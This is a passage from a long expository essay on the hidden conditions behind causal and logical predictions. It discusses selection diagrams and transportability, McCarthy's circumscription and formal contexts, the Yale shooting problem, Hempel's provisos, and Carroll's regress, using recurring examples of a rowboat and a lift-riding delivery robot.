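Each missing selection node represents a claim that some mechanism is the same in both places. Bareinboim and Pearl compare these claims to the assumptions represented by missing arrows in an ordinary causal diagram. In the age example, the crucial omission is the arrow from S to Y. By leaving it out, the modeller claims that a 70-year-old in New York would respond to the treatment as a 70-year-old in Los Angeles does. The diagram provides no test of this claim. A modeller who has compared aftercare in the two cities and found it identical draws the same diagram as one who has never thought about aftercare.

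She could avoid overlooking any difference in the mechanisms of her diagram by pointing a selection node at every variable, but Pearl and Bareinboim note that such a diagram prevents any exchange of information between the populations. She would have to work out the effect in New York from that city's records alone. To learn anything from the trial, she has to leave out at least one selection node, which requires knowledge of both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that this is more demanding than the knowledge needed to draw a diagram of one city.

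Selection nodes also cannot express some differences between places. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the standard theory requires the two places to share the same variables, the same arrows and the same meaning for an intervention, among other things. Arrows can change even in ordinary systems. In *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016) give the example of a car whose engine drives the wheels uphill, while the wheels drive the engine downhill. Pearl and Bareinboim exclude such reversals from the scope of their paper.

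Other requirements concern how people carry out the studies. According to *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (2026), both places must measure outcomes equivalently and implement the intervention consistently. If Los Angeles counted patients as recovered after three months without symptoms and New York counted them as recovered on the day they left hospital, Y would mean something different in each city. The trial must also have included the kinds of people the officials want to apply its result to. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) restricts transport to the range of characteristics that the experiment covered. If the trial admitted nobody over 75, it provides no recovery rate for that group, and the formula needs that rate to multiply by the group's share of New York's population.

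### What data can add

Pearl and Bareinboim mention that standard methods exist for testing a selection diagram against data, but don't discuss them. One approach comes from research on causal discovery, which tries to infer a causal diagram from patterns in data. Mooij and colleagues pool data sets from different settings and add context variables, which record the setting of each observation, such as its city, laboratory or experimental treatment. The modeller doesn't need to know in advance which other variables a context variable affects, because the algorithm can learn this from the pooled data.

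Let C record which of the two cities each patient lives in. If recovery still depends on C among patients of the same age who took the same treatment, a selection node may be missing from Y. But hidden factors that influence people's choice of treatment can produce the same pattern. The comparison would be much clearer if both cities had assigned the treatment at random, but then New York would have its own trial and wouldn't need the one from Los Angeles.

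Mooij and colleagues also show that failing to record part of the context can lead a modeller to a wrong conclusion. In their example, an experimenter flips a coin to decide which plants receive a daily solution of sugar in water and which receive nothing. If she records only the sugar, she may conclude that sugar makes plants grow. If she records the coin, the sugar and the water, she can conclude only that at least one of them does, which is correct. The name of a city is even less specific than "sugar solution", since it covers climate, hospitals, diet and much else. The officials could infer from a dependence on C that some condition differs, but not which one.

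In both examples, the context stays fixed whatever happens to the patients or the plants. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (Günther, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) studies contexts that the system itself can change, much as a robot striking matches in a sealed chamber uses up its oxygen. Its example is soil, which exchanges heat and moisture with the air differently when it is dry. Rain can wet dry soil, so the weather affects which context applies. Discarding all the data from wet soil to study dry soil creates a false correlation between rain and the heat carried off by evaporation. If the soil is dry despite recent rain, strong evaporation is a likely reason, so the two appear related in the remaining data even if neither affects the other. Günther and colleagues avoid this by choosing, for each statistical test, whether to use all the data or only the data from one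 context.

They describe a second difficulty that is closer to the lift's power supply. Suppose Y responds to a variable T only when T is above some threshold, and T almost never gets that high in one context. Data from that context will show no dependence of Y on T, even though the equation for Y is the same in every context. This describes the data accurately but would mislead an agent considering raising T. Their method also relies on the user to supply the context variable, so it can't discover a kind of context that nobody thought to record.

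When outcomes are available from both places, a test can show that it is wrong to assume the places are alike. *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining* (2026) uses scores that indicate whether an example was in a model's training data. Its method assumes that, for examples outside the training data, scores follow the same distribution in two domains after accounting for certain features. The paper checks this by grouping examples by how strongly those features point to one domain, then comparing the two domains' scores within each group. The results indicate that the assumption fails for two of the data sets, CINIC-10 and DomainNet. In some groups, the domains overlapped too little for a reliable comparison, so the assumption remained untested there.

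Researchers with records from many places can also check how stable a relationship has been. *proxymate* (2026) does this for easy-to-collect measurements that stand in for an outcome of interest. It measures how much the relationship between measurement and outcome has varied across past settings, and treats high variation as a warning that the relationship may not hold in a new one. A relationship that has held in thirty cities deserves more trust than one seen in a single city, but all thirty may share a condition that the next city lacks.

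Other recent work reduces the data needed from the new place, but not the assumptions. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) replaces individual records from the target population with summary statistics, but assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same distribution of outcomes in both populations. If the summaries cover only those characteristics, they can't reveal a difference in how people respond.

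*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) applies selection diagrams to agents that choose repeatedly among actions and can draw on data from earlier environments. If the delivery robot moved to a new building, it would reuse its equation for the lift unless its designer had pointed a selection node at L, in which case it would have to relearn how the lift responds to the button. Relearning might take a few presses, so the designer can reasonably add the node as a precaution, but in New York the same precaution would require a second clinical trial.

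## A rowboat's preconditions stated in logic

A modeller can use a selection node to mark a mechanism as doubtful and keep it out of her calculation. An agent that has to cross a river by rowboat can't exclude rowing from its reasoning, because it must decide whether to set off, and for that it needs a rule about when rowing works.

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed in 1960 a program that would store its knowledge as sentences of logic and choose its actions by deduction. He soon found that the rules about actions were hard to write. His 1980 paper *Circumscription* illustrates the difficulty with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, you need oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit together. You can keep adding requirements until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone else will still think of one you missed.

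This is the qualification problem, the difficulty of listing everything that must be true for an action to have its intended effect. The engineer ran into it when she added the maintenance lock to her list of conditions for the lift and then had to add the fire alarm.

### What rowing needs and what it leaves alone

The qualification problem is easy to confuse with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem concerns everything that an action does not change. Suppose a program is given the facts that a boat holds two people and that rowing takes it to the other bank. The program can't deduce from these facts alone that the boat still holds two people when it arrives. A designer has to add a sentence stating this, called a frame axiom, and another stating that rowing doesn't change the boat's colour. With 20 actions and 50 features of the world,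 the designer could need close to 1,000 such sentences, because most actions don't change most features.

Frame axioms are tedious to write, but a program could generate them from the designer's lists of actions and features. It couldn't generate a rowboat's preconditions the same way, because the designer has no list of the things that could stop a boat.

Both problems appear in a small set of axioms for moving and painting blocks on a table, given in McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1985 draft, published in 1986). Under one axiom, an object keeps its location through any event unless something is abnormal. This single axiom replaces the frame axioms about location. Under another, which deals with qualifications, an object that someone moves to a place ends up there unless something is abnormal.

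### Assuming that nothing is wrong

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that any conclusion drawn from a set of premises still follows when you add more. This suits mathematical proof but not reasoning about the rowboat. A program that deduced from its facts that the boat will get across would have to keep that conclusion even after someone added the fact that the boat leaks.

McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a rule for jumping to conclusions. It lets a program conjecture that the only things with a certain property are those that its facts force to have it. In the 1985 draft the property is usually abnormality, written *ab*. For the boat, two sentences are enough (¬ means "not" and → means "implies"):

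- ¬ab → cross: unless something is abnormal, the boat gets across
- leak → ab: a leak is abnormal

Each of the three terms can be true (1) or false (0). Of the eight combinations, five satisfy both sentences:

| leak | ab | cross |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Logicians call these five combinations the models of the two sentences. The boat fails to cross in two of them, so ordinary deduction can't establish that it will cross. Circumscription keeps only the models that make *ab* true as rarely as possible. Only the first row has no abnormality, so the program concludes that the boat gets across.

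Once the program is given the fact that the boat leaks, only the last two rows remain, and both contain an abnormality that the program can't avoid. The boat crosses in one and not in the other, so the program withdraws its conclusion that the boat will cross. It does not conclude that the boat will fail, which is reasonable because a boat with a slow leak may still get across a narrow river. McCarthy treats ostriches the same way. One axiom stops the program from inferring that an ostrich flies because it is a bird, and he needs a separate axiom to say that ostriches normally don't fly.

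The general definition is a formula. Let A be the conjunction of all the sentences about boats, now with *ab*, *cross* and *leak* as properties of an object x. Circumscribing *ab* while letting the other two vary gives:

A(ab, cross, leak) ∧ ∀ab′, cross′, leak′ [A(ab′, cross′, leak′) ∧ ∀x(ab′(x) → ab(x)) → ∀x(ab(x) ↔ ab′(x))]

In words, A is true, and no other way of assigning the three properties satisfies A while making fewer things abnormal.

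Nobody can build a sensor for *ab*, any more than for W, the catch-all variable in the match example, but circumscription determines what the program assumes without a reading. McCarthy concedes that, taken literally, the rule means only that a tool works unless it doesn't. He still thinks it is useful because it suggests making a plan to use the tool. Minimizing abnormality changes the agent's prediction, whereas Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of worlds by normality affected only what counts as a cause.

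The designer must also choose whether *leak* can vary, which the two sentences about the boat don't specify. The derivation let it vary, so the program could conclude that there was no leak. If the designer instead holds *leak* fixed, the program compares only models that agree about the leak. The first row remains as the best model without a leak, and the last two remain as the best models with one. The program can then conclude only that the boat crosses if it doesn't leak.

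McCarthy uses axioms about birds to show how much depends on this choice. If the program may vary which things fly but not which things are birds, it concludes that birds fly unless they belong to an exceptional kind such as ostriches. If it may vary everything, it can avoid all abnormality by concluding that there are no birds. He suggests storing the choice in a separate "policy" database and admits that this is somewhat unsatisfactory. An auditor who read every axiom about boats but not the policy wouldn't know whether the program assumed the hull was sound.

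A single abnormality property would also be too general, since every object is abnormal in some way. McCarthy therefore divides abnormality into aspects, so that a boat can be abnormal in its colour scheme but still normal in the aspect that affects crossing.

### Missionaries, cannibals and a bridge

McCarthy's best-known illustration is a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that holds two people. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the cannibals eat them. The usual method describes each state by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle begins at 331 and ends at 000, and one solution takes 11 crossings.

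McCarthy imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out either. If you add that there is no bridge, the person proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When you give up and tell them the solution, they object that the boat might leak or have no oars, and once you deal with that, they bring up a sea monster.

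The three-number description is right only if all of these suggestions are wrong, and the puzzle's text doesn't rule any of them out. Adding a sentence saying that nothing can go wrong and that there is no other way across would solve the problem, but McCarthy calls this cheating because people don't need it. Circumscription lets a program conjecture that the only relevant objects are those whose existence follows from the puzzle and common knowledge, which rules out the bridge, the helicopter and the horse.

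It also seems to rule out the oars, because the puzzle doesn't mention them either. McCarthy avoids this by making the common knowledge about boats say that a boat can cross unless something prevents it. The program then assumes that nothing prevents the crossing, including a lack of oars. The drawback is that the logic has to treat "something wrong with the boat" as a kind of object. McCarthy defends this by challenging anyone who dislikes such objects to express "the boat has something else wrong with it besides the leak" in their own formalism.

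If the puzzle mentioned a bridge, the program could no longer show that there isn't one. McCarthy wants this behaviour, but it depends on a convention that puzzles mention everything relevant. He says that for someone who met these six people on a real riverbank, the conclusion that there is no bridge would only be a hypothesis.

Some people suggested replacing this logic with probabilities, since a bridge that nobody has mentioned is unlikely. McCarthy answers that people settle on the normal reading of the puzzle before they have considered bridges or sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. His answer is more convincing for sea monsters than for leaks, because a boat-hire firm could count how many of its boats leaked last year, and a traveller who knew the figure should use it. In the 1985 draft, McCarthy agrees that ordinary probabilities would be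 fine where the numbers are available, and recommends circumscription where they are unavailable or inconvenient to use.

### What the program takes into account

Circumscription makes it easy for a program to act, but it can make an unchecked condition look like a checked one. In an example from the 1980 paper, a program wants to move block A, which is on block B, onto block C. Its facts include three things that could prevent this: one of the objects might not be a block, something might be on top of A or C, or A might be too heavy. The program circumscribes these facts and concludes that nothing else could prevent the move.

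The program then has to rule out all three. Its facts state that the objects are blocks. The only stated fact about their positions is that A is on B, so a second circumscription yields that nothing is on top of A or C. If the facts don't give A's weight, the program can conjecture that they would have included it if A were too heavy. It could therefore settle two of the three preconditions by further assumption, without observing or weighing the blocks.

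McCarthy acknowledges that such a conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. Circumscription settles the question of completeness by assuming that no relevant fact is missing, and the program makes this assumption again every time it plans an action.

The assumption is safest when somebody has a duty to mention exceptions. McCarthy gives the example of a customer who orders a bird cage and receives one without a top. He can refuse to pay even if he never said that his bird could fly. But if his bird is a penguin and he didn't say so, he can't complain that the builder wasted money on a top. This convention works whether or not most birds fly, because both sides know who has to mention the exception. A traveller who hires a rowboat can rely on a similar convention about leaks. But nobody has a duty to tell her about a tree that fell into the river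 last night, so not having heard of one is much weaker evidence that the river is clear.

Minimizing abnormality can also go wrong when one failure makes another more likely. McCarthy takes an example from the logician Raymond Reiter with two rules: a man normally lives where his wife does, and he normally lives where his employer is. One man's wife lives in Vancouver and his employer is in Toronto, so he must be an exception to at least one rule. Circumscription allows only one exception, which means he lives in Vancouver or Toronto. McCarthy points out that a person known to break one of these rules is more likely than others to break both. Similarly, if a hard frost has cracked one of two boats on a riverbank, the other may well have cracked too. A program that minimizes abnormalities will still treat the second boat as a usable spare, much as the agent with two matches relied on the second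 one in a room without oxygen.

An engineer inspecting such a program could find the axiom about leaks and fit a sensor in the hull, and she could add a sensor for each of the other listed preventers. But the assumption that nothing else is abnormal also covers the frost and the fallen tree. Nobody listed these, so she has no axiom to read and nothing to measure. The difficulty remains even in precise science. McCarthy notes that scientists try to write rules without exceptions, but that anyone who applies such a rule still has to judge that the model leaves out nothing important.

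### A gun that unloads itself

McCarthy's draft claimed that the blocks axioms solved the frame problem for their small world. Soon afterwards Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, who worked at Yale University, found a case where minimization gives an unwanted second answer. In the Yale shooting problem, a turkey called Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits for a moment and shoots at Fred. The axioms say that loading makes the gun loaded and that shooting a loaded gun at Fred kills him. To deal with the frame problem, the program assumes as few changes as possible. There are two ways to do this:

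| Action | Expected answer | Unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | Fred dies | Nothing changes |

Each answer contains two changes, and neither set of changes includes the other. Both answers are therefore minimal, so the program can't conclude that Fred dies. In the unwanted answer, the gun becomes unloaded for no reason, but there is one less change later because Fred survives.

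The same problem could arise when a traveller plugs a leak in the evening and rows at dawn. The program can suppose either that the plug stays in and the boat crosses, or that the plug falls out overnight and the boat stays where it is. Each account has one change besides the plugging. People prefer the first because they know of a cause for the boat's movement but not for the loss of the plug. Minimization depends only on which changes occur, not on whether anything caused them.

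Researchers had solutions by the end of the 1980s. Erik Sandewall's approach records when an action permits a condition to change, and then minimizes the permissions instead of the changes. Reiter (1991) replaced minimization with what he called successor state axioms. There is one for each condition that can change, and it gives the only ways in which the condition can be true after an action. For the gun:

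- The gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was already loaded and the action was not unloading it.

Waiting is a different action from unloading, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. The axiom also replaces the gun's separate frame axioms, because it covers every action in one sentence.

The "if and only if" means that only an unloading action can empty a loaded gun. If a friend removes the cartridge during the wait and the program has no record of it, the prediction will be wrong. An auditor could at least find the sentence that caused the error, whereas a program that minimizes changes contains no such sentence. But Reiter's axioms for changes don't state an action's preconditions, which need separate formulas. Someone still has to write down that the trigger must work and the powder must be dry, so the qualification problem remains.

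### Naming what a sentence assumes

While other researchers were repairing minimization, McCarthy was developing another way to handle unstated conditions. He wanted to name the whole set of circumstances in which a sentence is true and let a program reason about that named object. McCarthy (1986), in *Notes on Formalized Contexts*, already maintains that no context is absolutely general. McCarthy (1988), in *Reifying Context*, considers and rejects a fully explicit language whose sentences would be true regardless of context. Someone can make a sentence true in wider contexts, but in his view there is no "universal context" where the process stops.

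*Notes on Formalizing Context* (McCarthy, 1993) settled the notation. Its basic formula is ist(c, p), which means that the proposition p is true in the context c. A formal context is therefore an object in the logic that sentences can refer to, unlike Mooij and colleagues' context variables, which were part of a data set.

McCarthy explains contexts by example rather than defining them. In the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes is a detective who has had no wives, but in the context of US legal history, Holmes is a Supreme Court justice who has had one. A program that stored these facts without their contexts would treat Holmes as both a detective and a Supreme Court justice.

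Contexts would be of little use if nothing could move between them. A lifting axiom says how a truth in one context relates to a truth in another. McCarthy's worked example is a small theory about stacked blocks, which he calls above-theory. It contains the rule that if x is on y, then x is above y:

- on(x, y) → above(x, y)

This theory has no notion of time. A program that moves blocks around needs one, so its own context c uses a third term, s, for the situation in which something is true. Write C(s) for the context of a particular situation s. Three lifting axioms connect the two ways of speaking:

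- on(x, y, s) ↔ ist(C(s), on(x, y))
- above(x, y, s) ↔ ist(C(s), above(x, y))
- ist(above-theory, p) → ist(C(s), p)

The last one says that whatever is true in above-theory is true in every situation. Now suppose the program knows on(A, B, S0), meaning that block A is on block B in situation S0. It can work out that A is above B in six steps:

1. By the first lifting axiom, ist(C(S0), on(A, B)).
2. The program enters the context C(S0), where it can simply write on(A, B).
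3. By the third lifting axiom, the rule on(x, y) → above(x, y) is also true there.
4. From these two, it deduces above(A, B).
5. It leaves the context and records ist(C(S0), above(A, B)).
6. By the second lifting axiom, above(A, B, S0).

The result is obvious, but the derivation shows where each assumption enters. Anyone who doubts that the theory applies in every situation can question the third lifting axiom. The model F = M contained no comparable sentence, so an agent that carried it from a kitchen to a room without oxygen had no stated assumption to question.

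Lifting can also translate between vocabularies. In another of McCarthy's examples, a wire in a microwave oven carries the signal 0 when the door is open and 1 when it is closed. A lifting axiom turns "signal = 0" in the context of the wire into "the door is open" in the context of the oven. The axiom has its own background conditions. If a broken wire also read 0, the program would report that the door was open even when it was closed.

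Most facts will never get a tailor-made axiom, so a program needs a general policy. Akman and Surav (1997), in *The Use of Situation Theory in Context Modeling*, give one in McCarthy's style, which again uses an abnormality predicate. If a context c₂ is more general than c₁ and p is true in c₁, then p is true in c₂ unless p is abnormal with respect to the two. Suppose a program has the fact, from a context of calm lakes, that a rowboat with oars gets across, and has to lift it to a context that includes rivers in flood. If its axiom says "unless abnormal", the program must either assume that a flood makes no difference or already have the information that it does. If its axiom instead lists the conditions for lifting, someone has to complete the list. Either way, the qualification problem has moved from the rule about boats to the rule about contexts.

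Akman and Surav's own proposal represents each rule as a constraint with an explicit set B of background conditions under which the rule is reliable. For the rule that birds fly, B lists two conditions, that air is present and that the bird is not a penguin, and ends in an ellipsis. Akman and Surav quote the philosopher Jon Barwise, who observed that a person who makes a general claim may not know which conditions belong in B. To use a rule, their program searches the facts of its context for the opposite of each condition and assumes the condition holds if it finds none. The condition about air is written down, but the program treats an unexamined room the same as one found to contain air.

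### Microtheories in Cyc

R. V. Guha took formal contexts furthest in practice. He built them into Cyc, a large common-sense reasoning program, mostly as microtheories, and described the work in a 1991 technical report. McCarthy adopted Guha's notation in his own papers because it was already part of Cyc.

A microtheory is a theory of a limited domain, and above-theory is a small example. Akman and Surav describe each microtheory as having its own axioms and vocabulary, with the vocabulary fixing what its terms mean. Microtheories can rest on different assumptions about the world, and lifting rules in an outer context connect them. This lets many authors add to one knowledge base without first agreeing on the same assumptions.

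McCarthy describes a practical use for a similar arrangement. The US Air Force and General Electric each have a database that includes jet engine prices, but they make different assumptions about spare parts. Suppose one price covers the engine alone and the other includes a set of spares. A program that copied a price from one database to the other would introduce an error, even though both prices were correct under their own database's assumptions. If each database has its own context, a lifting axiom can convert between the prices by adding or subtracting the cost of the spares.

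Someone has to write that axiom, and the work grows quickly. With 100 microtheories, there are 9,900 ways to carry a fact from one to another. A hierarchy needs far fewer rules because specialized microtheories can inherit from general ones. But McCarthy's rules for inheritance between contexts apply only when nothing is abnormal, which is the assumption an auditor can't inspect.

McCarthy distinguishes poor contexts, which can be described completely, from rich ones, which can't. The context of a microtheory is poor, so an engineer auditing a microtheory of rowing could read all of its axioms and confirm that none mentions the current. She couldn't learn this much from a program that only assumes normality. But the river is at least as rich a context as a conversation, in which nobody can list everything the participants take for granted. Whether the microtheory fits this river today depends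 on a lifting rule, and she can't show that the rule's conditions are complete by reading the microtheory. She would also need a sensor for each condition she wanted to check, because naming a context doesn't establish whether its conditions hold.

### Stepping outside a context

McCarthy's most ambitious aim was a program that never gets permanently stuck with its current concepts. At any time, the program reasons within some outermost context, c₀, whose assumptions it leaves unstated. To question them, it moves to a new context outside c₀, called c₋₁, and rewrites every belief p as ist(c₀, p). For example, "boats cross rivers" becomes "in c₀, boats cross rivers". McCarthy called this step transcendence. The program can repeat it any number of times, and he considered the resulting regress harmless.

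McCarthy points out that the rewriting alone achieves nothing, because the new sentences are only longer versions of the old ones. It becomes useful when the program relaxes an assumption in the new context. He gives the example of "on" and "above", whose meanings presuppose gravity. People thought about weightlessness long before anyone travelled in space, though they made mistakes. Jules Verne, for example, thought that travellers to the moon would feel the Earth's pull until a turning point and the moon's pull after it.

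Suppose the program has only dealt with liquid rivers, and winter comes. In c₋₁ it could state that its old beliefs about boats hold only while the river isn't frozen. But it would first need the concept of ice and some reason to think that ice matters, and moving to c₋₁ supplies neither. McCarthy says that programs can always transcend their context if they are clever enough or if someone tells them how.

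In 1993 McCarthy wrote that nobody had yet tried to write a program that could leave its outermost context, and that when and how a system should do so was entirely open. In *Formalizing Context (Expanded Notes)*, McCarthy and Buvac (1997) wrote that full transcendence still seemed to require extensions to mathematical logic beyond the existing nonmonotonic methods. Akman and Surav reviewed the field that same year, six years after Guha's report on Cyc. They credited Guha and others with important advances, but judged that McCarthy's main purpose was still largely unfulfilled.

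## Whether stating conditions leads to an infinite regress

McCarthy thought that a program could step outside its context any number of times and that the resulting regress would be harmless. In the best-known story about a regress in logic, by contrast, Achilles keeps adding premises to an argument and never gets his listener to accept the conclusion.

Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), tells the story as a dialogue about three sentences adapted from Euclid:

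- A: things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other
- B: two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing
- Z: these two sides are equal to each other

The Tortoise accepts A and B but asks Achilles to treat him as someone who doesn't yet accept that Z follows. Achilles has to force him, by logic, to accept Z:

1. Achilles asks him to accept C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, as long as Achilles writes C in his notebook.
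2. Achilles says that Z now follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another "if" sentence and that he might fail to see its truth. Achilles writes it down as D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.
3. The Tortoise accepts D and still doesn't accept Z. Achilles protests that logic leaves him no choice. The Tortoise answers that anything logic tells him is worth writing down, so Achilles adds E: if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

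When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles and the Tortoise have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to the dialogue, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

A, B and Z can each be true or false, which gives eight combinations. C rules out only the combination where A and B are true and Z is false. D rules out none, because in the combination that C excludes, C is false, so the "if" part of D isn't met and D is still true. The same goes for E and everything after it, so from D onwards Achilles is writing tautologies, which are true in every possible case and contain no information about triangles. By contrast, the engineer ruled something out when she added the maintenance lock to her list of conditions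 for the lift, so her list keeps growing for a different reason than the notebook does.

In *The limits of expressibility*, Recanati (2002) discusses a customer who orders a steak and assumes it won't arrive encased in concrete. He gives two reasons why nobody can state all the assumptions behind such an order. The number of assumptions is indefinite, and stating one brings in others needed to interpret the statement. These reasons are easy to confuse, but the first concerns how many conditions there are, while the second concerns how anyone applies a sentence, which is the Tortoise's difficulty. A third obstacle is that the customer may lack the concept needed to state an assumption.

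### Conditions that depend on further conditions

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel found the first of these problems in physics, where one might have expected complete rules. Hempel (1988), in *Provisoes*, follows a prediction about a magnet through three steps:

1. Iron filings cling to a metal bar, so the bar is a magnet.
2. If someone breaks it in two, both pieces are magnets.
3. If someone hangs the pieces close together on long threads at the same height, they will turn until they form a straight line.

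Each step can fail even if the theory of magnetism is true. The bar might be lead with glue on it, though Hempel treats this as a separate problem about inferring a hypothesis from data. Breaking a magnet at a high temperature may demagnetize the pieces, a strong magnetic field from elsewhere could turn them parallel to each other, and a draught would also spoil the result. Hempel calls the unstated assumption that no such disturbance is happening a "proviso".

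He then asks whether anyone could state the proviso in full. His test case is a double star, two stars that move under each other's gravity. Let T be Newton's theory, S₁ the state of the stars now and S₂ their state later. The prediction has the form:

(P ∧ S₁ ∧ T) → S₂

P is the proviso that nothing except the two stars' gravity affects their motion. In this case, P can be written in one sentence: the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other. The sentence excludes friction, magnetism, radiation pressure and any influence that physicists haven't discovered. But to use it, an astronomer has to work out the total force, and her figure is correct only if she has included every influence. As Hempel observes, applying the restated proviso is therefore subject to provisos again.

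The regress of conditions can be set out as follows:

1. A list of specific conditions guarantees a prediction only if nothing outside the list interferes.
2. To show that nothing else interferes, someone has to consider what could interfere, which requires a second list.
3. The second list is enough only if it is complete.
4. Therefore no list of specific conditions establishes its own completeness, however long it gets.

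If this is right, the engineer can always extend her list, but it doesn't follow that infinitely many things can stop a lift. She needs the further conditions to get from the list to the prediction. "The power is on" is true or false without them. Step 2 can also fail in an artificial world, such as a simulated building whose code anyone can read in full.

For Hempel, a proviso requires that the astronomer has included every factor that is present and affects the outcome, which is more than using all the evidence available to her. He also attaches each proviso to a particular application of a theory. An engineer can't establish once and for all that nothing interferes with lifts, because the claim is a new one for each building and each call.

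Lange (1993) further concludes from Hempel's problem that people accept many statements as laws of nature without believing that the statements describe any actual regularity. One of his examples is the law of thermal expansion, which relates a metal bar's length to its temperature. If someone hammered a bar shorter while heating it, nobody would give up the law.

Hempel objects to the idea that we can avoid the regress by saying only that the prediction is probably true, which is similar to what Rudolf Carnap had suggested for the rules that connect theories to observations. Hempel says the theory of magnetism contains no figures for how often draughts disturb magnets, and he doubts that any theory supplies probabilities that can be used without provisos.

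However, an engineer can get such figures from records. If 3,000 lift calls in a row have succeeded, and future calls are like past ones, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will fail. This estimate includes failures from causes she has never thought of. The assumption that future calls will be like past ones is another proviso, and it would be false if the records came from months without a fire drill.

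The practical reply to the regress is that the purpose determines how many conditions to state. Carroll's dialogue opens just after Achilles has caught the Tortoise, which he could do because the infinitely many distances kept shrinking. An endless list of conditions can be harmless for the same reason. Suppose one condition fails in one call out of 100, the next in one out of 200, the next in one out of 400, and so on. Together they cause failures in at most one call out of 50. After the engineer has dealt with the first five, the rest can cause at most one failure in 1,600 calls, which is good enough for parcels. This reply stops the regress of conditions in practice only if she has grounds, from outside the list, for thinking that the remaining failures are rare. If no failures were acceptable, she would have no place to stop.

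McCarthy replies instead that an agent that can always leave its outermost context needs no final one, so it can state conditions as they come up. Astronomers worked this way when Newton's theory gave wrong predictions for the orbit of Uranus. They suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and the discovery of Neptune in 1846 confirmed this. They did not need a complete list of the solar system's contents to use the theory or to repair the prediction. McCarthy's reply therefore stops the regress of conditions for anyone who can tolerate discovering some of them afterwards.

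Adding conditions after a failure is also risky, as Hempel illustrates with a dispute over electric charge. Robert Millikan measured the charges on oil drops and found that they were all whole-number multiples of one minimum charge. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and found smaller charges. Millikan suggested that dust had settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, that some of the liquid had evaporated or that the battery had weakened. Ehrenhaft worked hard to rule out such causes and still got deviant results, which nobody has fully explained. Other physicists generally couldn't reproduce them, and Millikan won the Nobel Prize. But Millikan had left deviant measurements of his own unpublished, sometimes without even guessing what had disturbed them.

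Millikan was right about the charge. But Hempel warns that scientists can't routinely blame unspecified disturbances, because a theory protected this way would no longer predict anything. Likewise, a delivery robot that blamed every failed call on "something abnormal" would never revise its rule about the button.

### Applying a condition that is already stated

The Tortoise's difficulty would remain even if the list of conditions were complete. Achilles already has every fact he needs about the triangle, and his listener still doesn't draw the conclusion. Carroll doesn't state a moral, but the dialogue supports this argument:

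1. A stated rule leads to a conclusion only when someone applies it.
2. Suppose that applying a rule always required a further stated rule, saying that the first one applies here.
3. The further rule would also have to be applied, which would require another, and so on.
4. Nobody could then ever reach a conclusion.
5. People and programs do reach conclusions, so the supposition in step 2 is false.

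Some rules are therefore applied without another rule for applying them. This argument shows that an agent needs an ability that isn't one of its stated premises, whereas Hempel's leaves a list to extend. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's wiki page on the dialogue, *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer means "learning to do something".

In a computer program for deduction, the competence to draw inferences is in a piece of code separate from the stored premises A, B and C. The code looks for a stored "if" sentence whose conditions are also stored, and adds its conclusion to the store. It doesn't look up D first, and storing D would change nothing. Although the code isn't a stated premise, a programmer can still inspect it by reading it and testing it on examples.

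Rules are harder to apply when someone has to match their words to the world. According to the course page *Dreyfus*, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of artificial intelligence, argued that any attempt to model intelligence on rules faces a vicious regress. A set of teaching notes, *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), traces the problem to Ludwig Wittgenstein and illustrates it with chairs. We can't define a chair as something with legs and a back, because there are beanbag chairs, or as something to sit on, because a bicycle seat isn't a chair. Even what counts as a part of a chair depends on whether you are buying, painting or shipping it. A programmer might respond with rules for how context affects the concept, but someone then has to apply those rules too.

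The robot's condition that nobody is holding the lift has the same problem. Suppose a cleaner leaves a trolley in the doorway and goes to fetch a mop. The designer could add a rule that an unattended object counts as holding the lift. She would then need to say whether the trolley counts as unattended while the cleaner is ten metres away and about to return. At some point the robot has to classify what it sees without consulting another rule.

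Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, wrote that his book had become a view of "a bygone period of history", since the dream of building intelligence from rules and facts was ending. A neural network trained on camera images can now decide whether a lift is being held without a stated definition of "held", so it avoids Dreyfus's regress. The engineer's condition is still only partly stated, though. Her list includes "nobody is holding the lift", but the network's weights determine what counts as holding, so two robots with the same list could classify the trolley differently.

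John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), extends the point from rules to all thought and language. He holds that every belief, order or intention has a definite meaning only relative to the Background, which he defines as a set of capacities. He was taught the rules of baseball and the rule that Americans drive on the right, but nobody taught him rules for walking. He argues that even if someone wrote out the whole content of a mind as rules and beliefs, interpreting them would still require Background capacities.

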